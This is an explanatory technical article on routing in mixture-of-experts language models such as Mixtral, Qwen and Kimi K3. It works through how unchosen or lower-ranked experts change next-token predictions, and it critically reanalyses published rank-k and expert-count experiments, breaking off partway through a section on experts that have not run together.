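# Unchosen experts in mixture-of-experts language models: their effect on next-token predictions and what it shows about specialisation

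## How a mixture-of-experts layer selects experts and produces a prediction

A mixture-of-experts language model predicts text by running only part of its network at each step. Most of its layers contain several parallel networks, called experts. For each piece of text, a small router selects a few experts to run, and the others stay idle. Developers use this design because it lets a model have far more parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than it uses at each step. It has become common in large open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

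*Routing specialisation* is a regular link between kinds of token and the experts that receive them. Researchers can measure this by recording the router's choices. *Functional specialisation* is a difference in what experts compute, which shows as a changed prediction when one expert replaces another. Testing for it requires running an unchosen expert on the same token and comparing the predictions. People often merge the two, but an expert might receive nearly every comma in a text and still compute much the same thing as the other experts, so evidence of routing specialisation is not enough to establish functional specialisation.

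### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which changes them. A token's vector at a given point in the stack is called its hidden state. *Mixtral of Experts* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2024) describes Mixtral 8x7B, a Mistral AI model with 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

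Mixtral is a transformer, like nearly all current language models, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention comes first. It lets the hidden state at one position take in information from earlier positions, so that a pronoun can pick up something about the noun it refers to. A feed-forward network follows and works on each position separately. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) gives its standard form as

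FFN(x) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · x)

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Mixtral has a variant, SwiGLU, with a third matrix and a smoother function in place of ReLU.

Each of the two parts computes an update, which the layer adds to the incoming hidden state instead of overwriting it. The running total, from the first layer to the last, is called the residual stream. Because each layer only adds to this total, a poor update from one layer need not ruin the result.

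After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state by one more matrix to get a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. For example, in a vocabulary of three tokens, logits of 1.95, 0.69 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The model produces such a distribution at every position in the text as its prediction of the next token.

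### Routing one token through one layer

A mixture-of-experts layer leaves attention unchanged and replaces the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, each with its own weights. In Mixtral, every layer has eight experts, each an ordinary SwiGLU network. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives routing equations that fit most current open-weight models of this kind. Let x be the hidden state that enters the expert layer and Eᵢ(x) the output of expert i.

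1. The router multiplies x by a matrix W that has one row per expert, and adds a bias b: s = Wx + b. This gives one score per expert. (Mixtral's router has no bias.)
2. The layer keeps the k experts with the highest scores. This is top-k routing, and the resulting set S is the token's *route* at this layer.
3. A softmax over the scores in S gives each running expert a gate weight: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), where j runs over the experts in S. The gate weights add up to 1.
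4. Each expert in S processes x, and the layer forms the weighted sum y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x).
5. The layer adds y to the residual stream.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, and the router scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The exponentials of these scores are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which sum to 11.475, so a softmax over all four gives 0.644, 0.237, 0.087 and 0.032. With k = 2, only A and B run. Their shares sum to 0.881, and dividing each share by that sum gives gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269. Suppose also that the model's hidden states have two numbers, and that A outputs (1, 0) and B outputs (0, 2). The layer then adds their weighted sum, (0.731, 0.538), to the residual stream, so a residual stream of (3, 1) becomes (3.731, 1.538).

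C and D contribute nothing, because the layer never computes their outputs and their scores drop out of the result. C could still have mattered despite its small share, 0.087, because a low score limits an expert's weight when it runs beside higher-scoring ones, but not how different its output is. If the layer had run three experts and C had produced (−4, 1), the gate weights would have been 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the update would have been (0.305, 0.579), with a first number less than half as large as before.

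The router also scores the experts before any of them has run, using only x. It is much smaller than each expert. From the dimensions that Jiang and colleagues list, a Mixtral router has 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters per layer, and a single expert has about 176 million. A score is therefore a learned estimate, and it has to be tested to see whether it tracks how much an expert would help the prediction.

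All the selected experts take the same x and run in parallel, as Tian, Xu and Li (2026) note in *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* when they rank a route's members by score for their analysis. The ranking reflects only router scores, so the second-ranked expert does not revise the work of the first.

Models differ in how they convert scores to gate weights. Mixtral applies the softmax only to the two highest scores, which is equivalent to applying it to all eight and then rescaling the top two weights to sum to 1. Some other models skip the rescaling. In the four-expert example, such a model would multiply the outputs by 0.644 and 0.237, so the update would point in the same direction but be about 12 per cent shorter. Training fits the experts to the model's own rule, so an experimenter who applies the wrong one harms the predictions for reasons unrelated to the choice of experts.

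### What makes an expert unchosen

An *unchosen expert* is one that default top-k routing does not run for a given token at a given layer. Expert C in the example is unchosen for one token but may have the highest score for the next. If a Mixtral layer spread its work evenly, each expert would run for a quarter of all tokens. Experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks with separate weights, so Mixtral, with 8 experts in each of 32 layers, has 256 in total. Each token runs through 64 of them and leaves 192 unchosen.

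Without load balancing, the router can end up sending most tokens to a few experts while the rest learn little, which wastes parameters and overloads the hardware that holds the busy experts. Load balancing, often an extra term in the training objective, makes the router spread tokens more evenly. It uses aggregate counts, so it does not show what an unchosen expert would have done with a particular token.

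Each layer has its own router, and in that sense *Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava, 2026) is right to describe routing decisions as independent at each layer. But each router's input depends on which experts ran in earlier layers. If layer 10 runs a different expert for a token, it adds a different update to the residual stream, so the router in layer 11 scores a different vector and may select different experts. The same applies to every layer above it.

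Top-k selection can make a layer's output change abruptly. If the expert in k-th place scores 0.51 and the next one 0.50, a slight change in the hidden state can swap them, and the layer then replaces one expert's whole output with the other's. Such small gaps appear to be common in some layers. Sharma and colleagues recorded routing in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B over 878 prompts. The margin between the largest and second-largest routing weights was about 0.024 near layer 20 and about 0.006 at layer 37, out of 40 layers. This model selects eight experts, so selection depends on the gap between the eighth and ninth, not the top two, but weights this close together leave little room for wide gaps further down.

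Attention also carries the change to later positions, so changing one token's expert in an early layer can affect the predictions for the tokens after it. An experiment that changes a route in layer 1 and then lets the model run normally therefore measures the combined effect of the substituted expert and all the rerouting it causes. In the last layer, changing a token's expert affects only that token's prediction, and does so directly, because no router or attention follows. Results from the two kinds of experiment are hard to compare, and results from changing every layer at once are even harder to compare.

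### From eight experts to 896

Mixtral is a coarse model by the standards of 2026, with a few large experts in each layer. The name Mixtral 8x7B suggests 56 billion parameters, but the total is 47 billion because the eight experts in a layer share the same attention. About 13 billion are active for any one token. A *fine-grained model* divides its layers into many small experts and runs several of them per token. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B runs 8 of 128, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B runs 4 of 32. Some models add one or more *shared experts*, which run for every token regardless of the router's scores. Shared experts are meant to provide abilities that every token needs, such as basic grammar, so that each routed expert doesn't have to learn its own copy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B runs 8 of 256 routed experts plus one shared expert. A shared expert is never unchosen, so experiments on routing leave it in place.

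DeepSeek V3 already used this arrangement at the end of 2024, with 8 of 256 routed experts selected per token and one shared expert (jianyuh, 2025, *LLM Architecture Evolution*). The largest open-weight models now use more experts. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was on course to lead these models when it appeared in October 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). It is a further-trained version of Kimi K3, which has 896 experts, with 16 selected per token and 2 shared, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. K3.1 Pro very probably keeps these counts, because both versions have 2.8 trillion parameters and the main change between them, according to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, is a new attention mechanism in 24 of the 93 layers.

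Kimi K3 also departs from the plain scheme by running its routed experts on a compressed vector of 3,584 numbers, then expanding their combined output to the full 7,168 (SemiAnalysis, *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*). Its shared experts work at full width. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, another leading open model, has 384 routed experts per layer (Raschka, 2026, *LLM Architecture Gallery Changelog*). Its predecessor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, had the same number and used 8 of them per token (Xiaomi, *MiMo V2.5 Pro* model card).

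The share of a model's parameters used for each token has fallen accordingly. It is about 28 per cent for Mixtral. Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, gives figures of 17.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B, 10 per cent for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 3.7 per cent for Kimi K3.

| Model | Layers | Routed experts per layer | Run per token | Shared experts | Parameters, total / active | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
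| Mixtral 8x7B | 32 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 47B / 13B | Jiang and colleagues |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24 | 32 | 4 | 0 | 21B / 3.6B | Yoon and colleagues |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 16 | 64 | 8 | 0 | 7B / 1.3B | Yoon and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 27 | 64 | 6 | 2 | 16B / 2.4B | Yoon and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5B / 3.3B | Yoon and colleagues |
| Gemma4-26B-A4B | 30 | 128 | 8 | 1 | 25.2B / 3.8B | Tian and colleagues; Raschka |
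| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 40 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 35B / 3B | Tian and colleagues; Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | 93 (1 without experts) | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8T / 104B | Moonshot AI |

These counts affect what an experiment can do. A different route with the same number of experts uses the same amount of compute, which makes it an *equal-compute alternative* to the default. In one Mixtral layer there are 28 ways to pick 2 experts from 8, so researchers can try them all. GPT-OSS-20B has 35,960 routes per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B about 1.4 trillion and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B about 410 trillion. For the larger models researchers can only sample, and the best route they find may be much worse than the best available. Replacing a single expert also changes half the route in Mixtral, but only an eighth in a model that runs eight. Findings from one kind of model may not carry over to the other, and the models that Yoon, Tian and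 Sharma and their colleagues studied all have under 50 billion parameters, a small fraction of Kimi K3's size.

### Measuring a changed prediction

Once a different expert has run, the researcher has two probability distributions over the vocabulary and needs to say how far apart they are. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a default distribution P and an altered distribution Q it is

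KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(v) · ln(P(v) / Q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. It is zero when the distributions are equal and positive otherwise. Take the three-token vocabulary again, and let the default route give probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 while an alternative gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The three terms are 0.392, −0.139 and −0.069, and the divergence is 0.184 nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Order matters. With the alternative as P and the default as Q the result is 0.192.

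KL divergence measures how much a prediction changes, but not whether it improves. Measuring improvement requires the *realised token*, the one that actually comes next in the text. The cross-entropy loss at a position is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the realised token, and a lower loss is better. If the realised token in the example is the first of the three, the alternative route raises the loss from 0.357 to 0.916. If it is the second, the alternative route lowers the loss from 1.609 to 0.916. The KL divergence is 0.184 in both cases.

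One realised token is weak evidence of how good a prediction was, since a text could often have continued well in several ways. Researchers therefore average the loss over many positions, and some also choose their texts carefully. Yoon and colleagues, for example, score routes on solutions to mathematics problems whose final answers they have verified. Researchers often report the average as perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the mean loss. A model that gives three successive realised tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 has a mean loss of 1.386 and a perplexity of 4, the same as if it had spread its probability evenly over four tokens each time.

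All of these comparisons require the same text under both routes, but a model left to write freely will soon produce different texts under different routes. *Teacher forcing* avoids this by feeding the model a fixed text and scoring its prediction at each position. Whatever the model predicts, the next position continues from the fixed text. Sharma and colleagues, for instance, joined each prompt to a reference answer, ran the combined text through the model in one pass and counted how many of the reference tokens it predicted correctly. The method takes little compute and makes for a clean comparison, but it does not show how errors could build up in free writing, because the model always predicts from the fixed text rather than from its own earlier output.

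Letting the model write its own answer tests how a changed route affects the text it generates, which teacher forcing does not. In greedy decoding, the model takes the most probable token at each step, so a changed route has no effect on the output until it changes which token is most probable. A drop in the leading token's probability from 0.7 to 0.5 would leave a greedy answer unchanged. If the model instead samples, drawing each token at random according to its probability, the same drop immediately makes that token less likely to be chosen.

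Researchers often score sampled answers to problems with a checkable solution by pass@n, the chance that at least one of n attempts is correct. If c of N sampled answers to a problem are correct, they can estimate pass@n as 1 − C(N−c, n) / C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With 2 correct answers out of 10, pass@1 is 0.2 and pass@5 is 0.78. A change in routing can raise pass@n for large n while leaving pass@1 flat if the model gets some correct answers on problems where it had none, but slightly fewer on problems it usually solved.

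## What Mixtral predicts when every layer uses a lower-ranked expert

In *Unchosen Experts Can Contribute Too*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of what unchosen experts would have predicted. They ran Mixtral 8x7B with a single expert in each of its 32 layers, always from the same place in the router's ranking, a method they called rank-k routing. They then compared the resulting next-token predictions with the usual ones. Under rank-3 routing, for example, every layer runs only the expert with the third-highest score and gives it a gate weight of 1, whereas Mixtral normally splits the weight between the top two.

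The text came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with written-out solutions. Shi and colleagues fed Mixtral the questions and reference answers from the training set by teacher forcing, so every run saw the same tokens. They computed the KL divergence between the default distribution and the rank-k distribution at each answer token, then averaged the values. They did the same for a run that picked one expert at random in each layer, and for Mistral-7B, a separate, smaller model without experts from the same company.

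They also took averages over two kinds of token. "Expression" tokens are those inside mathematical expressions, which they found with pattern-matching rules. "Stopword" tokens are very common words such as "is" and "the", which they took from the list in NLTK, a language-processing toolkit.

| Run compared with default top-2 routing | All answer tokens | Expressions | Stopwords |
|---|---|---|---|
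| Rank 1 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| Rank 2 | 5.05 | 6.62 | 3.40 |
| Rank 3 | 10.21 | 12.16 | 6.84 |
| Rank 4 | 12.81 | 14.60 | 8.38 |
| Rank 5 | 15.80 | 17.52 | 11.06 |
| Rank 6 | 17.78 | 19.19 | 13.09 |
| Rank 7 | 19.47 | 20.50 | 15.40 |
| Rank 8 | 25.36 | 25.70 | 21.03 |
| One random expert per layer | 10.36 | 12.21 | 7.22 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

Shi and colleagues multiplied every figure in the table by 100,000. The resulting unit is unclear, but the rows can still be compared because the same factor applies to all of them.

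### How divergence grows with rank

Running only the top expert barely changes the average prediction. Running only the second-ranked expert changes it about 30 times as much, and the divergence keeps rising to rank 8, where it is five times as large as at rank 2.

Mixtral's experts are not interchangeable, and the router's ranking reflects real differences between them. The figures run from 0.17 to 25.36 across the ranks, with the random run in between. If the experts all computed nearly the same thing, every rank would give results similar to rank 1, and if they differed but the router ordered them arbitrarily, every rank would give results similar to the random run. This is evidence of functional specialisation in a minimal sense. It does not show what any expert is good at, and several features of the experiment inflate the size of the effect.

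The random run diverges about as much as the rank-3 run, and less than the average of the eight ranks (13.33). A random pick selects one of a layer's two highest-scoring experts a quarter of the time. Those layers may partly correct the hidden state, whereas a rank-8 run uses the lowest-scoring expert at every layer.

Mistral-7B is a different network with far fewer parameters, but its predictions are about 20 times closer to Mixtral's normal predictions than those of the rank-2 run are. Two competent models given the same arithmetic solution will mostly predict the same next token, so the rank-2 run's much larger divergence looks more like damage than like a reasonable alternative prediction.

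### Arithmetic, function words and spelling

From rank 2 upwards, predictions diverge more on mathematical expressions than on stopwords. At rank 2, divergence is 31 per cent above the average for all tokens on mathematical expressions and 33 per cent below it on stopwords. Shi and colleagues concluded that lower-ranked experts handle function words and punctuation fairly well, but that their predictions diverge where a token requires reasoning.

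The pattern fades as the rank gets lower. At rank 8, expressions diverge only 1.3 per cent more than the average token, though stopwords remain 17 per cent below it. At rank 1 the pattern reverses, with expressions 23 per cent below average and stopwords 25 per cent above. Mistral-7B shows a milder form of the same reversal. Greater divergence on arithmetic therefore appears when the top-ranked expert is missing, and is not a general result of changing the network.

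Individual tokens show more of what is going on. Shi and colleagues printed the divergence for every token of one answer, to a problem about a girl who practises dance for one hour on Tuesdays, two on Thursdays, and twice as long on Saturdays as on Tuesdays. The solution works out Saturday's hours as 2 x 1 = 2 and ends "1 + 2 + 2 = 5. The answer is 5." Some of its tokens, in the same units as before:

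| Token | Rank 1 | Rank 2 | Rank 4 | Rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "2", the result of 2 x 1 | 0.00 | 17.88 | 4.55 | 18.05 |
| The second "+" in the final sum | 0.00 | 18.14 | 19.35 | 28.72 |
| "5", the result of the final sum | 0.00 | 15.52 | 17.82 | 13.19 |
| "5", repeated after "The answer is" | 0.00 | 1.02 | 21.14 | 38.88 |
| "is", before the repeated answer | 0.00 | 0.66 | 2.11 | 2.29 |
| "atur", in the middle of "Saturdays" | 0.00 | 0.14 | 57.47 | 49.99 |

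At rank 2, the results fit the reasoning account well. The three largest divergences in the answer are at the second plus sign, the product and the sum. Predicting that plus sign requires working out that Saturday's hours are still missing from the total. Once the model has written the sum, repeating the 5 is easy, and the divergence there is small.

At rank 4, this explanation no longer fits. The largest divergence in the answer, 57.47, is on "atur", where the model only has to continue spelling a day of the week it has already begun. Divergence is now also higher where the model copies the 5 than where it computes it, and at rank 8 it is almost three times as high. By that point the model seems to have lost abilities far more basic than arithmetic. One answer cannot establish this, but it is consistent with the shrinking expression gap in the averages.

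The split between token types may have another cause. KL divergence depends on both how certain the default prediction was and how bad the alternative is. Suppose a broken model gives three tokens equal probability. If the default probabilities are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the divergence is 0.987 nats, but if they are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it is 0.010 nats. The digit after an equals sign usually has one right value, while a sentence can often continue with any of several function words. Some of the gap may therefore reflect this difference in certainty rather than a difference in reasoning. Shi and colleagues did not compare expressions and stopwords that the default model found equally predictable, which would have separated the two explanations.

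The steady rise with rank also holds only for the averages. At a single position, a run that uses lower-ranked experts can come much closer to the default prediction than one that uses higher-ranked experts. For the second number in the final sum, the divergence is 32.52 at rank 6, 2.68 at rank 7 and 33.42 at rank 8.

### The problem of the unit

The figures are implausibly small if they are ordinary KL divergences. Dividing them by 100,000 gives 0.0000017 nats for rank 1 and 0.00025 nats for rank 8. By Pinsker's inequality, two distributions with a KL divergence of D nats differ by at most √(D/2) in the probability of any token. For rank 8, that would limit the average difference to about 1.1 percentage points. Mixtral would then predict almost exactly what it normally does even when all 32 layers use only their lowest-ranked expert.

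For rank 1 the limit would be less than 0.1 percentage points. Differences that small could change a greedy answer only where two tokens were almost exactly tied. But Shi and colleagues found that running one expert instead of two cuts Mixtral's accuracy on GSM8K from 61.79 to 45.19 per cent, and such ties seem unlikely to explain a fall of 16.6 points.

The likely explanation is that the KL divergence was averaged over the vocabulary. A KL divergence is a sum with one term for each token in the vocabulary, and Mixtral's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so taking the mean instead makes the result 32,000 times too small. This mistake is easy to make in PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, because the default "mean" setting of its KL function does not return the true KL divergence, according to PyTorch's documentation. The setting divides by the length of the probability vector (here,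 the vocabulary size) as well as by the number of examples, according to a reply in the forum thread *KLDiv loss reduction*. Multiplying by that length gives the correct value.

Shi and colleagues may have taken the mean over the vocabulary when they computed their divergences, though the evidence is circumstantial. They tested their method against DoLa, a decoding method that compares the predictions a model would make from its last layer with those it would make from earlier ones. *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) includes a similar token-by-token chart of divergences, also multiplied by 100,000. An implementation of DoLa on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and code, takes the mean over the vocabulary. This is harmless there because DoLa uses the divergences only to find which layer's prediction differs most.

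That is an inference, since the paper gives no formula for the averaging. If it is right, multiplying any figure in the tables by 0.32 converts it to nats. The average is then 0.05 nats for rank 1 and 1.6, 3.3, 4.1, 5.1, 5.7, 6.2 and 8.1 nats for ranks 2 to 8. It is 3.3 nats for the random run and 0.08 for Mistral-7B.

These sizes are plausible. A useless model that gave all 32,000 tokens equal probability would diverge from the default by at most 10.4 nats, and rank 8 would be most of the way to that limit. The figure for "atur" at rank 4 would be 18.4 nats, which is above the limit but still possible, because a model that gives a wrong token high probability can diverge further than one that spreads probability evenly.

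The paper also does not specify which distribution comes first in the formula, and PyTorch's function takes its two inputs in the opposite order to the usual notation. The order could change the exact figures but is unlikely to matter for differences as large as those between rank 1 and rank 8.

### Which experts ran in each test

Shi and colleagues tested whether ranks 1 and 2 run only experts that default routing would have chosen, and whether ranks 3 to 8 run only unchosen ones. On GSM8K, they counted how many of the experts in each rank-k run were absent from the default route for the same token and layer.

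| Run | Share of running experts that were unchosen |
|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 2.81% |
| Rank 2 | 46.21% |
| Rank 3 | 72.62% |
| Rank 4 | 80.54% |
| Rank 5 | 84.61% |
| Rank 6 | 87.79% |
| Rank 7 | 90.44% |
| Rank 8 | 90.96% |

The assumption holds exactly in the first layer, because no expert has run yet and the router scores the same hidden state in both runs. The second-ranked expert there is always part of the default route. In later layers, the routers score hidden states that the substituted experts have changed, and the difference from the default run grows with each layer. The second-ranked expert in the altered run is then often one that default routing would have left out.

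When every layer uses its rank-1 expert, the run stays close to the default path, and only 2.81 per cent of the experts used are outside the pair Mixtral would normally choose. By rank 3 the run has drifted far from that path, with 72.62 per cent of experts outside the default pair, slightly below the 75 per cent expected if experts were picked at random. Even at rank 8, about one in eleven of the experts used comes from the default pair.

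Each rank's result therefore reflects an altered path through the whole network. The rank-2 result does not measure the effect of each layer's usual second expert, and the rank-8 result does not come purely from unchosen experts.

In their presentation slides, Shi and colleagues state that their decoding method, which draws on rank-k runs, can use "nearly 50% or more of unchosen experts". That figure is the share of running experts that were unchosen, not the share of unchosen experts that ran. The second share is about 8 per cent in a rank-2 run, because each Mixtral layer leaves six experts unchosen for a token and the run uses one expert per layer, which is an unchosen one 46 per cent of the time.

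### What else the experiment changed

Rank-2 routing changes which expert runs and also reduces the number of experts running from two to one. Rank-1 routing controls for the reduction because it also runs one expert at weight 1. Its low divergence suggests that the number of experts matters much less than which one runs.

The control is weaker than it looks, because dropping the second expert changes a layer's output less than dropping the first. Let the top two experts in a layer output E₁ and E₂, with gate weights g₁ and g₂ that add up to 1. The default output is g₁E₁ + g₂E₂. For the same input, running only the top expert shifts this output by g₂(E₁ − E₂), and running only the second shifts it by g₁(E₂ − E₁). With the gate weights of 0.731 and 0.269 from the example in the previous section, the second shift is 2.7 times as large. The top expert always has the larger weight, so part of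 the jump between rank 1 and rank 2 comes from the gate weights, however useful the second expert may be.

Lower-ranked experts also ran under conditions that did not occur in training. During training, a Mixtral expert processed a token only when the router ranked it in the top two, and always alongside another expert. In a rank-6 run, an expert processes tokens for which the router gave it a low score, and it supplies the layer's whole update alone. Poor predictions are therefore unsurprising, and they do not show what the same expert would do at a weight of 0.09 alongside the usual two.

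Errors then build up over the 32 layers. They also build up across positions, because the rank-k rule applies to the question and to earlier answer tokens. When the model predicts the final sum, it attends to altered representations of all the earlier tokens.

Changing a single layer can have a much smaller effect. Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, removed experts from one layer at a time in OLMoE-1B-7B, a model that runs 8 of 64 experts per layer. Removing the seven highest-weighted of the eight chosen experts raised the average loss by less than 0.083 nats for each of the five early and middle layers they tested, and by 0.431 nats for the last layer. Mixtral's rank-2 run diverges by 1.6 nats on the inferred scale, and much of that could come from effects accumulating across layers. The comparison is loose because OLMoE spreads its work over many more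 experts than Mixtral does, and because Engmann and colleagues removed experts instead of substituting others for them.

A single expert may also be responsible for some of the damage. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that a few experts produce extremely large output values on which the rest of the model depends. Mixtral has one such "super expert" among its 256, in one of the earliest layers. In the instruction-tuned version, its largest output value was 5,600, and the next-largest from any expert was 302. Such extreme values help create attention sinks, which are positions that later tokens attend to heavily, almost regardless of content.

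Su and colleagues removed this one expert. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 57.32 to 24.34 per cent, and perplexity on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, rose from 3.84 to 6.23. Removing experts at random had almost no effect. If the router usually ranks the super expert first for the tokens that need it, choosing rank 1 keeps it and choosing any other rank skips it, which would widen the gap between rank 1 and the rest.

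Nobody has shown that this happens, since Su and colleagues did not test rank-k routing. It is also unlikely to explain the whole effect, because the rise in perplexity amounts to 0.48 nats of loss per token, less than a third of the inferred rank-2 divergence, although the two figures come from different texts. Repeating the rank-k runs with that one layer left on its default route would show how much the super expert contributes.

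### Divergence, quality and conflict

Shi and colleagues described the rise in divergence with rank as a growing gap in "next-token prediction capability". Divergence measures how much predictions differ, so it cannot show by itself that the rank-k predictions were worse. They had the reference answers and could have checked this directly by reporting each run's loss on them.

It is still reasonable to conclude that the lower-ranked runs predict worse on average. When a model's probabilities match how often each token comes next, replacing them with another set raises the expected loss by the KL divergence between the two. If the default model is even roughly calibrated on these answers, a divergence of 1.6 nats would multiply perplexity by about five. However, a lower-ranked run might give the right token more probability at positions where the default route is mistaken, and an average divergence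 cannot show whether it does.

The paper's broader claim is that different experts "do not always act synergistically" and may conflict. The divergences are compatible with conflict, but large divergences from the default would also arise if experts produced noise on unfamiliar tokens.

Two experts that complement each other would also produce a large divergence. For example, one might supply the information that a number comes next and the other might supply which number, so either alone would predict badly. Telling these cases apart requires running the experts together and checking whether adding one makes the other's contribution less useful. Rank-k routing can't test this because it never runs two experts in the same layer.

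A change with a small divergence can still be harmful. In Mixtral, rank-1 routing means running one expert per layer instead of two, which lowers GSM8K accuracy from 61.79 to 45.19 per cent. That is a loss of more than a quarter of the correct answers, even though the change's average divergence is below Mistral-7B's.

Accuracy, unlike divergence, depends on a whole answer generated by the model, in which one wrong digit can spoil everything after it. In a 100-token answer, an extra 0.3 per cent chance at each token of an error that ruins the answer would lower accuracy from 61.79 per cent to about 45.7 per cent. An average over tokens can easily hide this sort of risk. The split by token type doesn't show it either, because at rank 1 the mathematical expressions diverge less than the average token.

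## Running more or fewer experts than the model was trained with

Rank-k routing runs a lower-ranked expert in place of the default ones. A milder change keeps the default experts and adds the next ones in the router's ranking. In a model like Mixtral, the gate weights of the running experts always sum to 1, so an added expert takes its weight from the others. If the default output of a layer is y, and the added expert has output E and gate weight g, the new output is

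y′ = (1 − g)y + gE

In the four-expert example from the first section, expert C had a weight of only 0.090 when it was added to A and B. Under rank-3 routing, it would have run alone with a weight of 1. An added expert therefore influences the prediction much less than a substituted one. It also runs in conditions closer to those in training, alongside the experts that the router ranks highest.

### Mixtral with one to eight experts

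Shi and colleagues ran Mixtral with every number of experts from one to eight, using the same number in all layers and greedy decoding. They tested it on GSM8K, on StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and on MBPP and HumanEval, two sets of short Python programming problems. They did the same with DeepSeekMoE-16B, a fine-grained model that by default runs six routed experts and two shared ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

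| Routed experts run | Mixtral, GSM8K | Mixtral, StrategyQA | Mixtral, MBPP | Mixtral, HumanEval | DeepSeekMoE-16B, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.19 | 64.87 | 38.60 | 26.83 | 4.32 |
| 2 (Mixtral's default) | 61.79 | 72.83 | 46.20 | 33.54 | 10.92 |
| 3 | 63.84 | 73.45 | 44.20 | 34.15 | 15.47 |
| 4 | 62.93 | 74.37 | 46.20 | 37.20 | 16.98 |
| 5 | 62.02 | 73.53 | 44.80 | 34.15 | 17.82 |
| 6 (DeepSeekMoE's default) | 59.14 | 73.23 | 44.00 | 29.88 | 18.95 |
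| 7 | 57.32 | 72.31 | 43.80 | 29.27 | 19.71 |
| 8 | 57.70 | 72.18 | 42.40 | 31.71 | 19.41 |

On GSM8K, Mixtral scores highest with three experts and falls below its default two-expert score with six or more. Using only one expert lowers the default score by 16.6 points, compared with 4.1 for using all eight.

The best number of experts is three on GSM8K, four on StrategyQA and HumanEval, and either two or four on MBPP. These differences are weak evidence that the best number varies by task. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain from two experts to four is six problems. GSM8K has 1,319, which gives each score a standard error of about 1.3 points, and the gain from two experts to three is 2.05 points. Picking the best of eight results after seeing them also exaggerates the benefit. The decline at higher numbers is better supported, because scores on all four benchmarks are lower with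 eight experts than at their peak, by 6.1 points on GSM8K.

DeepSeekMoE's scores change less than Mixtral's around the default number of experts, but its fine-grained design may have little to do with the difference. Going from six experts to seven or eight changes DeepSeekMoE's score by less than 1.6 points on each of the four benchmarks. However, eight experts is only a third more than DeepSeekMoE's default, but four times Mixtral's. When Mixtral runs three experts instead of two, its scores also change by only about two points or less.

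Perplexity also worsens when too few experts run. *EAT* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of experts by token and layer, and found that Mixtral's perplexity fell as the average number rose. Perplexity was 4.3 with one expert and levelled off at an average of about 1.36 experts. Each layer ran either one or two experts, so at that average the second expert ran in about 36 per cent of cases. The second expert may therefore matter mainly for a minority of tokens and layers. Li and colleagues never ran more than the default two experts, so their results don't show the effect of adding more.

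### Explanations from an earlier image model

Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues reported the same rise and fall in an image classifier three years before the Mixtral experiments, in *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts* (2021). Their classifier routes image patches to experts the way a language model routes tokens. They trained small versions with one, two or five experts per patch, then ran each with different numbers of experts and no further training.

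The models still performed well when the number of experts changed moderately. The model trained with one expert improved clearly when it ran one or two more, and the model trained with two improved slightly with three or four. When the model trained with five ran three to seven, it did about as well as models trained with those numbers, but it did much worse with one. Running far more experts than in training eventually lowered performance, especially in the model trained with one expert.

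Riquelme and colleagues suggested two causes for the decline: the total of the gate weights changes, because their model does not rescale them to sum to 1, and experts that suit the patch less well begin to contribute. They also speculated that experts trained in groups of five might become "more team-players" than experts trained alone. Later work on language models has examined both the weights and the idea of teamwork.

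### Experts that have not run together

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Elastic MoE*, attribute the decline to using experts in combinations that the model was not trained on. A model trained with two experts per token has learned to combine certain pairs. When it runs six, many of them have rarely or never processed the same token in training, so their outputs may not add up to a useful update.

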